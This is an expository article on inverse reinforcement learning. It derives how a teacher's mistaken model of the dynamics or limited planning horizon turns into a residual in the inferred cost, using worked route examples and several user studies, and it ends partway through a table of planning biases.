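# Residual inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a teacher's cost function when the teacher plans with an approximate model

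## Inferring a cost from someone who plans

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a stated objective and searches for good behaviour. The person whose behaviour is recorded is called the teacher, demonstrator or expert, and the algorithm or robot that infers the objective is called the learner. Ng and Russell posed the problem under this name in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They saw it as a way to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Control theorists had worked on a version for linear systems, called inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

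Most of these methods assume that the teacher knows how the world responds to actions. But people often plan with a simplified or mistaken model, so the learner has to separate the teacher's preferences from the teacher's errors.

### The planning problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a cost function c(s,a) that gives the cost of taking action a in state s, dynamics P(s′|s,a) that give the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the car's position and speed, an action might be turning or braking, and the cost might be the minutes lost plus a penalty for danger. Much of the literature uses a reward instead, which is the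 cost with its sign reversed, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

A rule for choosing actions is a policy, written π(a|s). The cost-to-go J(s) is the expected total discounted cost from state s onward. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min_a [ c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) J(s′) ]

In words, the cost-to-go of a state is the cost of the best action now plus the discounted cost-to-go of the state it leads to. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Applying the right-hand side to two guesses for J shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. A planner can therefore find the solution by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, though convergence is slow when γ is close to 1.

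J depends on both P and c, so someone who assumes different probabilities computes a different cost-to-go from the same cost, and may act differently.

### Many costs for one behaviour

The learner has a set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and looks for a cost that explains them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a city driver to show why this is more useful than copying the actions. Learning to turn right at a certain junction doesn't help a robot at a junction the expert never visited, but if it learns to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

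The trouble is that behaviour underdetermines the cost. If every action costs zero, every policy is optimal, the teacher's included. Multiplying the cost by a positive constant changes nothing either. There is also a less obvious family of equivalents: take any function h of the state and replace c(s,a) with

c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The new cost adds a term when the teacher enters a state and subtracts it when the teacher leaves, so the ranking of policies does not change. But the formula depends on the dynamics P, and Rawat and Rust point out that two costs related in this way generally lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. Separate theorems address which costs can be told apart and what evidence that requires.

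Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng aimed only to imitate the teacher, without recovering the true cost. They assumed that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, c(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might count minutes and stop signs and θ holds their weights. Any policy with the same expected discounted feature totals as the teacher's then has the same expected cost, whatever the weights are. Matching the totals is therefore enough for imitation, but it leaves the weights undetermined. Ziebart and colleagues later objected, as Rawat and Rust recount, that margin-based methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy, and the features always miss something that the expert cared about.

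### The soft-optimal teacher

A strictly optimal teacher never takes an inferior action, so under that assumption a single slip in the data rules out the true cost. The common way round this is to let the teacher choose each action with a probability that falls exponentially in its expected total cost. Such a teacher is soft-optimal, or Boltzmann-rational. Write Q(s,a) for the expected total cost of taking a now and continuing in the same soft manner. Three equations then define the teacher:

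Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) J(s′)

J(s) = −log Σ_a exp(−Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(J(s) − Q(s,a))

The first two equations together form the soft Bellman equation, which differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the minimum over actions with a smooth function of all the Q values. The third is the choice rule. If two actions have expected total costs of 2 and 3, the teacher takes the lower-cost one about 73 per cent of the time; if the gap is 3, about 95 per cent. The scale of the cost therefore determines how reliably the teacher chooses the better action. Many authors make this explicit by dividing Q by a temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the teacher is almost always optimal, and when it is very high, the teacher chooses almost uniformly at random.

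*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the exponential form, in terms of rewards, from a constrained optimization problem. The problem is to find the policy with the most random actions among all policies whose expected feature totals equal the teacher's. Maximizing randomness, measured as entropy, avoids assuming anything beyond the data and gives maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning its name. The multipliers that enforce the constraints are the weights of the reward, and the solution satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

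The model has two versions, which differ in how they handle the dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 version applies the entropy principle to whole trajectories. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, write it with costs, making the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(−cost). Where each action has one certain outcome, this agrees with the three equations above. Where outcomes are random, Gammelli and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, and Gleave and Toyer show that this introduces a bias. Multiplying by a transition probability p is the same as adding −log p to the trajectory's cost, so a good enough outcome can outweigh an unlikely transition. If a shortcut succeeds one time in ten, the added cost is about 2.3, and a lucky run that saves more than this counts as more probable than the safe route. The model therefore describes a teacher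 who acts as though they could influence chance outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 version removes this bias by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the teacher's own choices given the current state.

### Fitting the cost to the actions

Given a choice rule, the learner can estimate the cost by maximum likelihood, finding the cost parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable. The log-probability of one action is J(s) − Q(s,a), and both terms depend on θ through the planning problem. The procedure therefore has two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ, which yields the policy of a soft-optimal teacher with that cost. The outer loop compares this policy with the demonstrations and adjusts θ, and then the inner loop runs again.

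The adjustment has a simple form. For a cost that is linear in features, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

(expected discounted feature totals under the current policy) − (the teacher's totals)

Suppose the current cost function predicts ten minutes on the motorway, but the teacher spent four. The learner raises the cost per motorway minute until the predicted and actual totals match. This match is the constraint in the entropy problem, so the two derivations lead to the same condition. For non-linear costs, such as neural networks, the gradient of the cost replaces the features. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) obtains the gradient of Q in the discounted case by unrolling the soft Bellman equation one step at a time.

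In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the J terms cancel in pairs when summed over a trajectory, and on average the log-likelihood reduces to the cost-to-go at the start minus the discounted cost of what the teacher did. The terms cancel only if the states that follow each action in the data occur with the probabilities used in the planning problem. Gleave and Toyer meet this condition by assuming that the teacher acts in the same decision process that the learner solves, and they note that the condition holds only approximately for a finite sample.

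The inner loop also takes most of the computing time. The number of operations in one pass over all states is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has N^d states. Finn and colleagues observe that most early algorithms solved a full decision process at every outer step, which required perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Their method reverses the nesting by updating the cost inside a search for a good policy. It estimates the necessary averages from the physical robot's trajectories.

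### The same equations in econometrics

Economists had reached these formulas by the late 1980s. Rust extended McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, in a field now known as dynamic discrete choice. In these models the person chooses deterministically, but each action carries, besides its ordinary cost, a small momentary advantage or drawback that the person sees and the researcher does not. If these shocks are independent and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look random to the researcher and have exactly the same probabilities as the soft-optimal teacher's. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm of 1988 already used the two loops, solving the Bellman equation in the inner loop and searching over parameters in the outer loop. Rawat and Rust call the maximum-causal-entropy method of 2010 "nearly isomorphic" to these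 models.

Machine learning researchers usually interpret the randomness as mistakes or a taste for variety, while econometricians interpret it as reasons that the researcher cannot see. Neither interpretation explains a strange action as the result of a false belief about its consequences.

Both traditions have worked in practice. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out sample. A later system for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Route prediction is a favourable case because a road network is close to deterministic and a taxi driver knows it well.

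### The cost, the true dynamics and the teacher's model

The equations so far contain one set of dynamics, P, which does two jobs. It governs what happens after the teacher acts, and it governs what the teacher expects to happen. Separating the jobs leaves three objects: the cost c, the true dynamics P, and the teacher's model P_T, meaning the next-state probabilities that the teacher believes in and plans with. The teacher's plan then obeys

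Q_T(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P_T(s′|s,a) J_T(s′)

where J_T is the cost-to-go computed under P_T. The recorded actions come from Q_T, while the recorded next states come from P. The matched-dynamics assumption is that P_T equals P. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, note that most existing algorithms make it. Economists make it too, under the name of rational expectations. Algorithms that learn from recorded transitions without ever writing down P are no exception, because, as Rawat and Rust stress, they assume implicitly that the teacher expected the transitions that occurred.

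Reddy and colleagues give two everyday cases in which the assumption fails. A driver skids unintentionally on an icy road after braking in a way that would have been right on dry asphalt. A tennis player misjudges where a stroke will send the ball and hits it into the net. Such errors can be systematic. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people neglected or underestimated inertia, and their judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newton's mechanics. In Reddy and colleagues' own study of 12 people playing the video game Lunar Lander, a fitted model of the players' beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

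Practice does not always correct distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis servers, who almost certainly want to win the game. Taking that objective as given, the researchers estimated what the servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances, and traced suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Inference is harder when neither the objective nor the beliefs are known in advance. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) estimates both together and recovers them for a simulated agent.

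A good fit to the data is no evidence that the learner's assumed dynamics match the teacher's. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial solution, which in terms of costs is c(s,a) = −log π(a|s), so that the more rarely the teacher takes an action, the higher its cost. This makes J zero in every state, so the dynamics drop out of the soft Bellman equation and the cost reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly under any P. A learner with a flexible enough cost can therefore explain every action it observes while being wrong about the teacher's beliefs.

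One response is to keep a simple base model and add a correction, or residual, for what the model leaves unexplained. The name "residual inverse reinforcement learning" does not refer to a single algorithm, and "residual" has several meanings. A dynamics residual is the difference between two models of the world, such as P_T minus P. A cost residual is a term added to a base cost so that the sum reproduces the behaviour. An optimality residual is the amount by which a demonstration violates the mathematical conditions for an optimum. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the residual is a corrective action added to the output of an imitation policy. The closest match by title is *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025), short for maximum-entropy residual-Q inverse reinforcement learning. Its residual is a reward added to the one underlying an existing robot policy,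 so that the sum reflects what a supervising human wants. It does not correct for any false beliefs the human holds.

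## How the teacher's wrong beliefs end up in the inferred cost

A learner that assumes the true dynamics P can exactly reproduce the choices of a teacher who plans with a mistaken model P_T, but to do so it must add a cost residual to the teacher's real cost. A simple formula gives this cost residual in terms of the dynamics residual P_T − P, the difference between the teacher's model and the true dynamics.

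### From a wrong model to a wrong cost

A teacher who is soft-optimal for the cost c and plans with P_T satisfies the three equations of the soft-optimal teacher, with P_T in place of P. These equations give the cost-to-go J_T, the choice probabilities π_T, and the expected total cost Q_T of each action. Q_T is c plus the discounted average of J_T under P_T.

The learner needs a cost c′ for which a soft-optimal planner with dynamics P chooses every action with the probabilities in π_T. One way to get there is to have the planner arrive at the teacher's own Q_T and J_T, since these two fix the probabilities. With dynamics P and cost-to-go J_T, the expected total cost of an action is c′(s,a) plus the discounted average of J_T under P. Setting this equal to Q_T(s,a) gives

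c′(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) J_T(s′) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P_T(s′|s,a) J_T(s′)

and moving the sum from the left side to the right gives the result:

c′(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ [P_T(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] J_T(s′)

The argument so far assumed that the planner's cost-to-go is J_T, but a planner computes its own cost-to-go from c′ and P, so we still need to show that the result is J_T. We substitute J_T into the soft Bellman equation for c′ and P. By the definition of c′, the expected total costs are then Q_T, and −log Σ_a exp(−Q_T(s,a)) is J_T. So J_T solves the equation, and when γ is below 1 it is the only solution. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this uniqueness in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* much as for the ordinary Bellman equation, by showing that the largest gap between two solutions is at most γ times itself and so must be zero.

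For each possible next state, the added term takes the error in the teacher's predicted probability (the teacher's probability minus the true one), multiplies it by the cost the teacher expects from that state onward (the cost-to-go), and sums the results. The term is zero when the teacher predicts an action's outcomes correctly or confuses only outcomes with the same cost-to-go. If the teacher overestimates the chance of a bad outcome, the term is positive and the teacher appears to dislike the action more than is really the case. Underestimating that chance makes the term negative, so the action appears attractive in itself.

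J_T depends on the cost c and on everything that can happen later, so the same false belief produces a different residual in each task. Even if a learner could measure the residual on one task, it could not correct for the false belief on the next task by subtracting that residual.

When the cost also depends on where the teacher lands, so that it has the form c(s,a,s′), the wrong belief enters at a second point. The teacher then misjudges the immediate cost as well as the later cost, and the residual becomes

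Σ_s′ [P_T(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] [c(s,a,s′) + γ J_T(s′)]

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the name S′-redistribution for changes to a reward that leave its expected value the same under a given transition function. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, the learner can treat such changes as harmless. But a change that preserves the expected reward under P will generally alter it under P_T, and a teacher who plans with P_T will then respond to the altered reward.

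### Every cost that fits is wrong

The formula gives one cost that fits the behaviour, and there are others. Cao and colleagues show that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces that policy together with v as the value function. Written for costs, it is

c_v(s,a) = −log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Choosing v = J_T gives the c′ derived above, and choosing v = 0 gives the trivial solution −log π(a|s). Cao and colleagues check the size of this family by counting. With n states and k actions, the cost has n × k entries, but the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value of v per state.

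The teacher's true cost c belongs to this family only if c and P together produce the observed policy, that is, only if the false belief changed none of the teacher's choices. Otherwise, every cost that fits the behaviour perfectly is wrong, whichever rule the learner uses to choose among them.

More data of the same kind does not help. As Cao and colleagues note, in a long enough record the action frequencies converge to the teacher's policy and the next-state frequencies converge to the true transition probabilities P. Outcomes the teacher expected appear in the record only if they happened, so a learner with unlimited data recovers the true dynamics and keeps the whole residual in its cost.

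Whether this is a defect depends on what the cost is for. *Explicable Policy Search* (2022) concerns robots that give up some task performance to behave as their human teammates expect. A single surrogate reward that mixes the person's reward with their belief about the dynamics is enough for that purpose. An earlier workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, calls learning the two separately "largely inefficient and unnecessary". But the mixture is not enough for a robot that is supposed to get people what they want, as a small example shows.

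### A short route and a detour

A teacher can reach a goal by a short route that costs 1 or by a detour that costs 5. A fall costs 100. The short route is in fact perfectly safe, but the teacher believes that it carries a one-in-three chance of a fall. There is no discounting, so γ is 1. (The uniqueness proof needs γ below 1, but here every route comes to an end, so a planner can compute the cost-to-go backwards from the end and gets only one answer.)

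The teacher expects the short route to cost 1 + 100/3, or about 34.3, so the detour looks much better to it. For the learner, P_T − P is +1/3 for the fall, where J_T is 100, and −1/3 for a safe arrival, where J_T is 0. The residual is therefore 33.3, and the learner overestimates the cost of the short route by that amount, putting it at 34.3. This inferred cost is 29.3 higher than the detour's, although the teacher's real cost for the short route is 4 lower.

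Suppose the learner moves to a new map where the detour costs 20. Its model correctly gives no chance of falling on the short route, but its inferred cost for that route is still 34.3, so it takes the detour and incurs a cost of 20 instead of 1. It would accept any detour costing up to 34.3. Better information about falls cannot change this, because the learner's probabilities were already correct and the teacher's mistaken belief about falls is now part of the inferred cost.

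The teacher would also take the detour on this map, so comparing the learner with the teacher would show perfect agreement. Their choices differ when the danger itself changes. In the table, the teacher believes throughout that the short route carries a one-in-three chance of a fall.

| New map | Real expected cost of the short route | Teacher's estimate | Learner's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
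| Detour costs 20 | 1 | 34.3 | 34.3 | Teacher and learner both take the detour, wrongly |
| Detour costs 50, and the short route really has a 1/3 chance of a fall | 34.3 | 34.3 | 67.7 | Teacher takes the short route; learner takes the detour, wrongly |
| Detour costs 5, and a net cuts the cost of a fall to 3 | 1 | 2 | 34.3 | Teacher takes the short route; learner takes the detour, wrongly |

On the second map, the learner counts the danger twice, once as a real probability and once as the extra cost left over from the teacher's belief. On the third map, the extra cost is still based on a fall cost of 100, and the net does not reduce it.

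The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the short route carries a one-in-three chance of a fall but the teacher thinks it is safe. The teacher takes it at a believed cost of 1, the residual is −33.3, and the learner concludes that walking the short route has a cost of −32.3, as if the teacher enjoyed it. A learner with this cost would prefer the short route with a 30 per cent chance of a fall to a safe alternative that costs nothing. The Lunar Lander players in Reddy and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake. They appeared to underestimate the strength of gravity, and they often crashed. A learner that assumed the game's real physics would have to lower the cost of the thruster choices that led to the crashes.

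Transferring a cost to new dynamics is hard even when the teacher's beliefs are correct. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in one environment leave some components of the reward undetermined, so the reward transfers only to dynamics where those components don't matter. Their method chooses the environments in which the expert should demonstrate, and it relies on the expert acting optimally in each one. If the expert acts suboptimally, as a teacher who carries the same false belief into every environment does, their guarantees include an extra error proportional to the suboptimality.

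### When only the chosen route is visible

The figure of 33.3 holds only if the learner knows the teacher's choice probabilities, but in practice it has a finite list of trips. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 29.3 means the teacher takes the short route about twice in ten trillion trips, so any realistic list contains only detours.

From such a record the learner can tell only that the short route must cost more than the detour. If it knows that the detour costs 5, the surcharge must be at least 4, but the data set no upper limit. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that, if the teacher is strictly optimal, a reward that is positive for the observed action and zero for all others is always consistent with the behaviour, whatever the positive number is. A soft-optimal model does not determine the surcharge either. Each further increase in the cost of the short route makes the recorded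 detours slightly more probable, so maximum likelihood has no finite answer.

The learner's route on the new map depends on how it breaks the tie. With the smallest possible surcharge, the short route costs about 5, so the learner takes it rather than the detour, which costs 20. This choice is right only by luck. With any surcharge above 19, the learner takes the detour. Ng and Russell's rule of separating the observed policy from its rivals as widely as possible favours the larger surcharge.

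Noisier choices give the learner more information. At a temperature of 10, a teacher with the same beliefs takes the short route on about 5 per cent of trips. If the learner knows the temperature, it can use that frequency to recover the gap of 29.3 and hence a cost of 34.3. This is an accurate estimate of the true cost plus the residual, not of the true cost alone, and the learner can't separate the two using choice probabilities.

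### Simulated teachers and a coffee robot

The derivation shows that an error must appear, and experiments with simulated teachers, whose true reward is known, show how serious it can be. Reddy and colleagues ran maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations from a grid-world teacher with false beliefs about the dynamics. The algorithm failed to learn the teacher's reward when it used the real dynamics, but succeeded on the same kind of demonstrations when it used an estimate of the dynamics the teacher believed in. The failure therefore came from the wrong assumption about the teacher's beliefs.

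Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, found that the inferred reward can be the opposite of the true one. Their simulated person rated a robot's movements on a grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The person believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up, and so approved of commands that actually moved the robot away from the reward. Two methods that used the true dynamics instead of estimating the person's belief converged towards the opposite of the person's reward. One of them was Gong and Zhang's own method with belief estimation switched off. The distance between the learned and the true reward was 26.7 in that version and 12.2 when the method also estimated the belief. Swapping two commands is a crude misconception, and few real ones will reverse a preference so completely.

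Gong and Zhang also ran a study with human participants, who rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could carry an umbrella at the risk of spilling. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. The researchers made the humanoid less likely to spill when carrying an umbrella, but participants expected the reverse. Participants also said they minded more if the humanoid got wet. When Gong and Zhang inferred preferences from the ratings using the true dynamics, people instead seemed to mind more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The mechanism is probably the one in the formula. Someone who wants the humanoid dry but expects a spill will give its umbrella trips lower ratings, which look like indifference to the rain when interpreted using the true spill rates. Only 12 valid responses remained in each group, and the groups differed in their preferences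 as well as their beliefs, so the study cannot isolate the effect of belief.

### A randomised trial of beliefs and feedback

To isolate the effect of wrong beliefs, a researcher has to change what people believe while keeping what they want the same. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, did this in a randomised controlled trial in which 211 participants helped to plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each map was a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes. For each map the researchers computed two sets of best routes, both with a penalty of 1 per step and 100 for a hole. One set assumed stable ground. The other assumed that on any square next to a hole Elfie slips towards it with probability 1/3, which is the false belief in the two-route example.

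All participants first saw both terrains, dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of them. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a given plan and drew their own route, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and habits. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read either that the ground was stable and cliff edges were "completely safe", or that the tiles were extremely slippery and Elfie could fall off an edge. Both texts described the ground without advising which route to choose, because the test would not have worked if people had merely followed instructions. Afterward, everyone again rated how likely Elfie was to slip.

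Participants gave feedback through three games, with five scored rounds of each. In one they chose between two routes, in another they corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and in the third they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan. The researchers scored each participant by how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

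They used a mediation analysis to split the effect of the instruction into a part that ran through the rated chance of slipping and a remainder. On the grassy maps, the safe instruction lowered that rating by 1.33 standard deviations compared with the danger instruction, and each standard deviation increase in the rating moved the feedback 0.45 standard deviations towards the cautious routes. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.593. The indirect effect was −0.327 on the icy maps and −0.460 on average, with a 95 per cent interval for the average from −0.649 to −0.283. So people who wanted the same thing gave systematically different feedback, partly because they held different beliefs about the ground.

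Part of the instruction's effect did not pass through the measured belief. With the slip rating held constant, the instruction still had a direct effect of −0.475 on grass and −0.662 on ice. The measured belief accounts for a little over half of the total effect (direct plus indirect) on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the direct effect may be belief that a measure as rough as a single five-point rating missed, and some may be obedience to the tone of the text. Only the instruction was randomized, so the link from belief to feedback rests on differences between people. Cautious people may both rate slips as more likely and prefer longer routes, although the baseline measurements should remove some of this confounding.

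Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, which suggests that switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem. The three did not include demonstrations, the usual input of inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers used the first round of route drawing only as a baseline and left a final round out of the analysis. They also did not run a learning algorithm on the feedback, so the trial shows that beliefs shape what people tell a learner, but not how large the resulting error in the cost would be.

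Participants were never shown a plan being carried out, because watching Elfie cross an edge safely would have changed their beliefs partway through the study. Outside the laboratory, such observations might correct a misconception, though Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let the robot attempt the move that would correct it. The sample was also narrow, since about 97 per cent of participants were students, nearly all at Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. The two instructions were direct opposites, whereas real misconceptions about a car or a robot arm are usually subtler.

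*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives some support from a more realistic setting, driving. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, and others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. All of them then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more carefully. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the careful clips more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect, with 46 people per group), though neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The study concerned beliefs about the car's competence rather than the physics of the road, but both kinds of belief have a similar effect on someone judging a clip that stops before the end of the journey, because both change the cost the person expects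 after the clip ends.

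## Teachers who know the dynamics but plan imperfectly

A teacher can know exactly how the world responds to actions and still choose badly. Chess players know every rule, but they can't search far enough ahead to play perfectly. For such a teacher, P_T equals P, so the dynamics residual is zero, but a learner that assumes unlimited planning still infers the wrong cost function.

The simplest limit is a short horizon. The teacher looks h steps ahead, takes one action, and plans again from the next state. To estimate costs, the teacher starts from J_0 = 0 and applies the soft Bellman equation h times, each time computing Q_k and J_k from the previous J_{k−1}. The teacher chooses actions according to Q_h, so the number h carries the whole limit. A learner that assumes unlimited foresight can reproduce these choices exactly with the cost

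c′(s,a) = c(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [J_h(s′) − J_{h−1}(s′)]

The derivation is the same as for false beliefs. A full planner that uses this cost computes the same Q_h and J_h as the teacher. The subtracted sum is a cost residual, equal to the extra cost that one more step of lookahead would have revealed. If an action has bad consequences just beyond the teacher's planning horizon, the learner infers that the teacher likes the action.

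### Three drivers at a junction

A driver at a junction can go left or right, and each road has three stages. The stages on the left cost 1, 1 and 10, because the third has a toll gate. Each stage on the right costs 2. The left road costs 12 in total and the right road costs 6, so a soft-optimal driver who plans the whole trip goes left about once in 400 trips.

A driver with a horizon of 2 compares 1 + 1 with 2 + 2 and goes left on 88 per cent of trips. A second driver plans the whole trip but wrongly believes that the gate is open and free four days in five. This driver expects a toll of 2, making the total costs of the two roads 4 and 6. The gap is again 2, so the second driver also goes left on 88 per cent of trips. A third driver makes no mistake but minds the toll less, putting its cost at 2, and therefore turns left just as often, so the record of turns at this junction cannot distinguish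 the three drivers.

For the driver with the short horizon, the formula gives the first stage on the left a cost of −9 instead of 1, and the first stage on the right a cost of 0 instead of 2. The roads then total 2 and 4, as the driver saw them. The toll is still 10, but the learner adds a false bonus of 10 for turning left. On another map, it might turn into that road only because of the bonus.

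If the gate moves to the second stage, the short-sighted driver now compares 11 with 4 and turns right, while the other two go left as often as before.

### Planning a few steps at a time

Engineers control machines with the same pattern of planning, acting and replanning, which they call receding-horizon control. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to systems with many continuous variables. To save computation, they limit the learner's planning, not the teacher's, to a horizon of K steps. At each time step, the learner samples control sequences K steps long, gives more weight to those with lower cost, and compares them with the part of the demonstration that starts at that step. It then adjusts the cost function to reduce the difference, executes the first control and moves to the next step. The method models the teacher's errors only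 as Gaussian noise on the controls.

The choice of K mattered on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a task of 1,000 steps. With K = 5 the method learned quickly but stalled at a score of about 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072 in under a million simulator steps, and with K = 100 it reached 3,083 in more than ten million. Xu and colleagues also proved that errors accumulate slowly. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's K-step controls and the demonstrated ones is less than ε at every step, the distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2), where T is the length of the task.

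This bound applies only to behaviour, not to the cost. Xu and colleagues warn that a cost learned with local planning may depend on the optimizer. The residual formula suggests a reason. If the teacher looked more than K steps ahead, a K-step learner can match the teacher's behaviour only by including later consequences in the immediate cost.

A short horizon can also trap a planner in a loop. Suppose the short-sighted driver can turn round at a cost of 1. After the first stage on the left road, the driver sees the gate and goes back, but at the junction the left road again appears to have the lower cost, so the driver takes it again. A common remedy is to add an estimate of the cost-to-go at the end of the horizon.

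Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) learn this estimate together with the cost in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's movements from the robot's, and its output serves as the reward for a short-horizon planner. In a simulated driving task with four demonstrations, the planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, although the goal could be 15 times further away, and used a simple vehicle model that ignored slipping and suspension. When the car could start anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square, the planner handled far more starting points than GAIL, a standard method that trains a fixed policy against a similar classifier.

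Han and colleagues also trained a small real car in simulation from a single recorded drive. Its mean deviation from the demonstrated path was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.56 for GAIL and 0.37 for a planner that used GAIL's reward after training. They measured how well the car drove but not how close the learned cost was to the demonstrator's. Here too, the short horizon and approximate model are the learner's.

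### Search that stops early

A fixed horizon cuts off every plan the teacher considers at the same depth. A search budget instead limits how many possibilities the teacher examines, so the teacher may follow one promising plan to its end and never look at a better one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people this way. The simulated person does a limited amount of search, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then repeats both steps.

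Suppose someone carries the shopping to a locked door, then walks back to the car for the keys. This model easily explains the behaviour, because the first round of search stopped before it reached the lock. Under a soft-optimal model, each step towards the door is either an unlikely mistake or evidence that the person wanted to be at the door.

The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of weighted guesses, each containing a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It gives more weight to guesses that predict the next action, and saves computation by extending the plans only as new observations arrive. It can infer goals from behaviour that includes backtracking and irreversible failure, but it does not infer a numerical cost.

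Physical tasks add another level, since a person can carry out a good plan clumsily. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, invert a task-and-motion planner, a program that first chooses a sequence of operations, such as picking up a cup and placing it on a table, and then finds the grasps and motions. Their teacher has two rationality parameters. β_plan controls how reliably the teacher picks a good strategy, and β_traj controls how close the movements come to the cheapest ones. The model scores each strategy by its free energy:

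F = −(1/β_traj) log E[exp(−β_traj C)]

Here C is the cost of one way of carrying out the strategy, and the average is taken over many ways, with failures counting as zero. Lower is better, so a strategy with many low-cost executions scores better than one that works only with a lucky grasp. Two parameters let the model describe a teacher who chooses sensibly but moves badly, whereas a single temperature would make the choices and the movements equally erratic.

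The method infers a short program that describes the task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model proposes programs, and for each one the planner scores how rational the demonstration would have been if that program were the teacher's intention. To compute this score, it generates strategies the teacher could have used but didn't, because a detour is evidence of a hidden subgoal only if a more direct plan was available.

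Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on simulated tabletop tasks and on a real robot arm. On the simulated spatial tasks with three demonstrations, the inferred programs produced correct behaviour in new scenes 59 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent when the language model worked without the planner's scores. On four long tasks with the real arm, the planned behaviour was correct 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three, but only 10 per cent after three without the planner's scores. Four tasks are a small sample, and the score only approximates the full probability model. The comparison shows that it helps to consider what else the teacher could have done, but it doesn't show that people plan with these two parameters.

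### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model many different planning limits in the same form. Each simulated teacher plans by repeating the Bellman update with one part changed. The paper uses rewards instead of costs.

| Bias | Change to the update | Parameter | Behaviour it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Stops after h updates | h | Heads for a small reward nearby and ignores a larger one far away |
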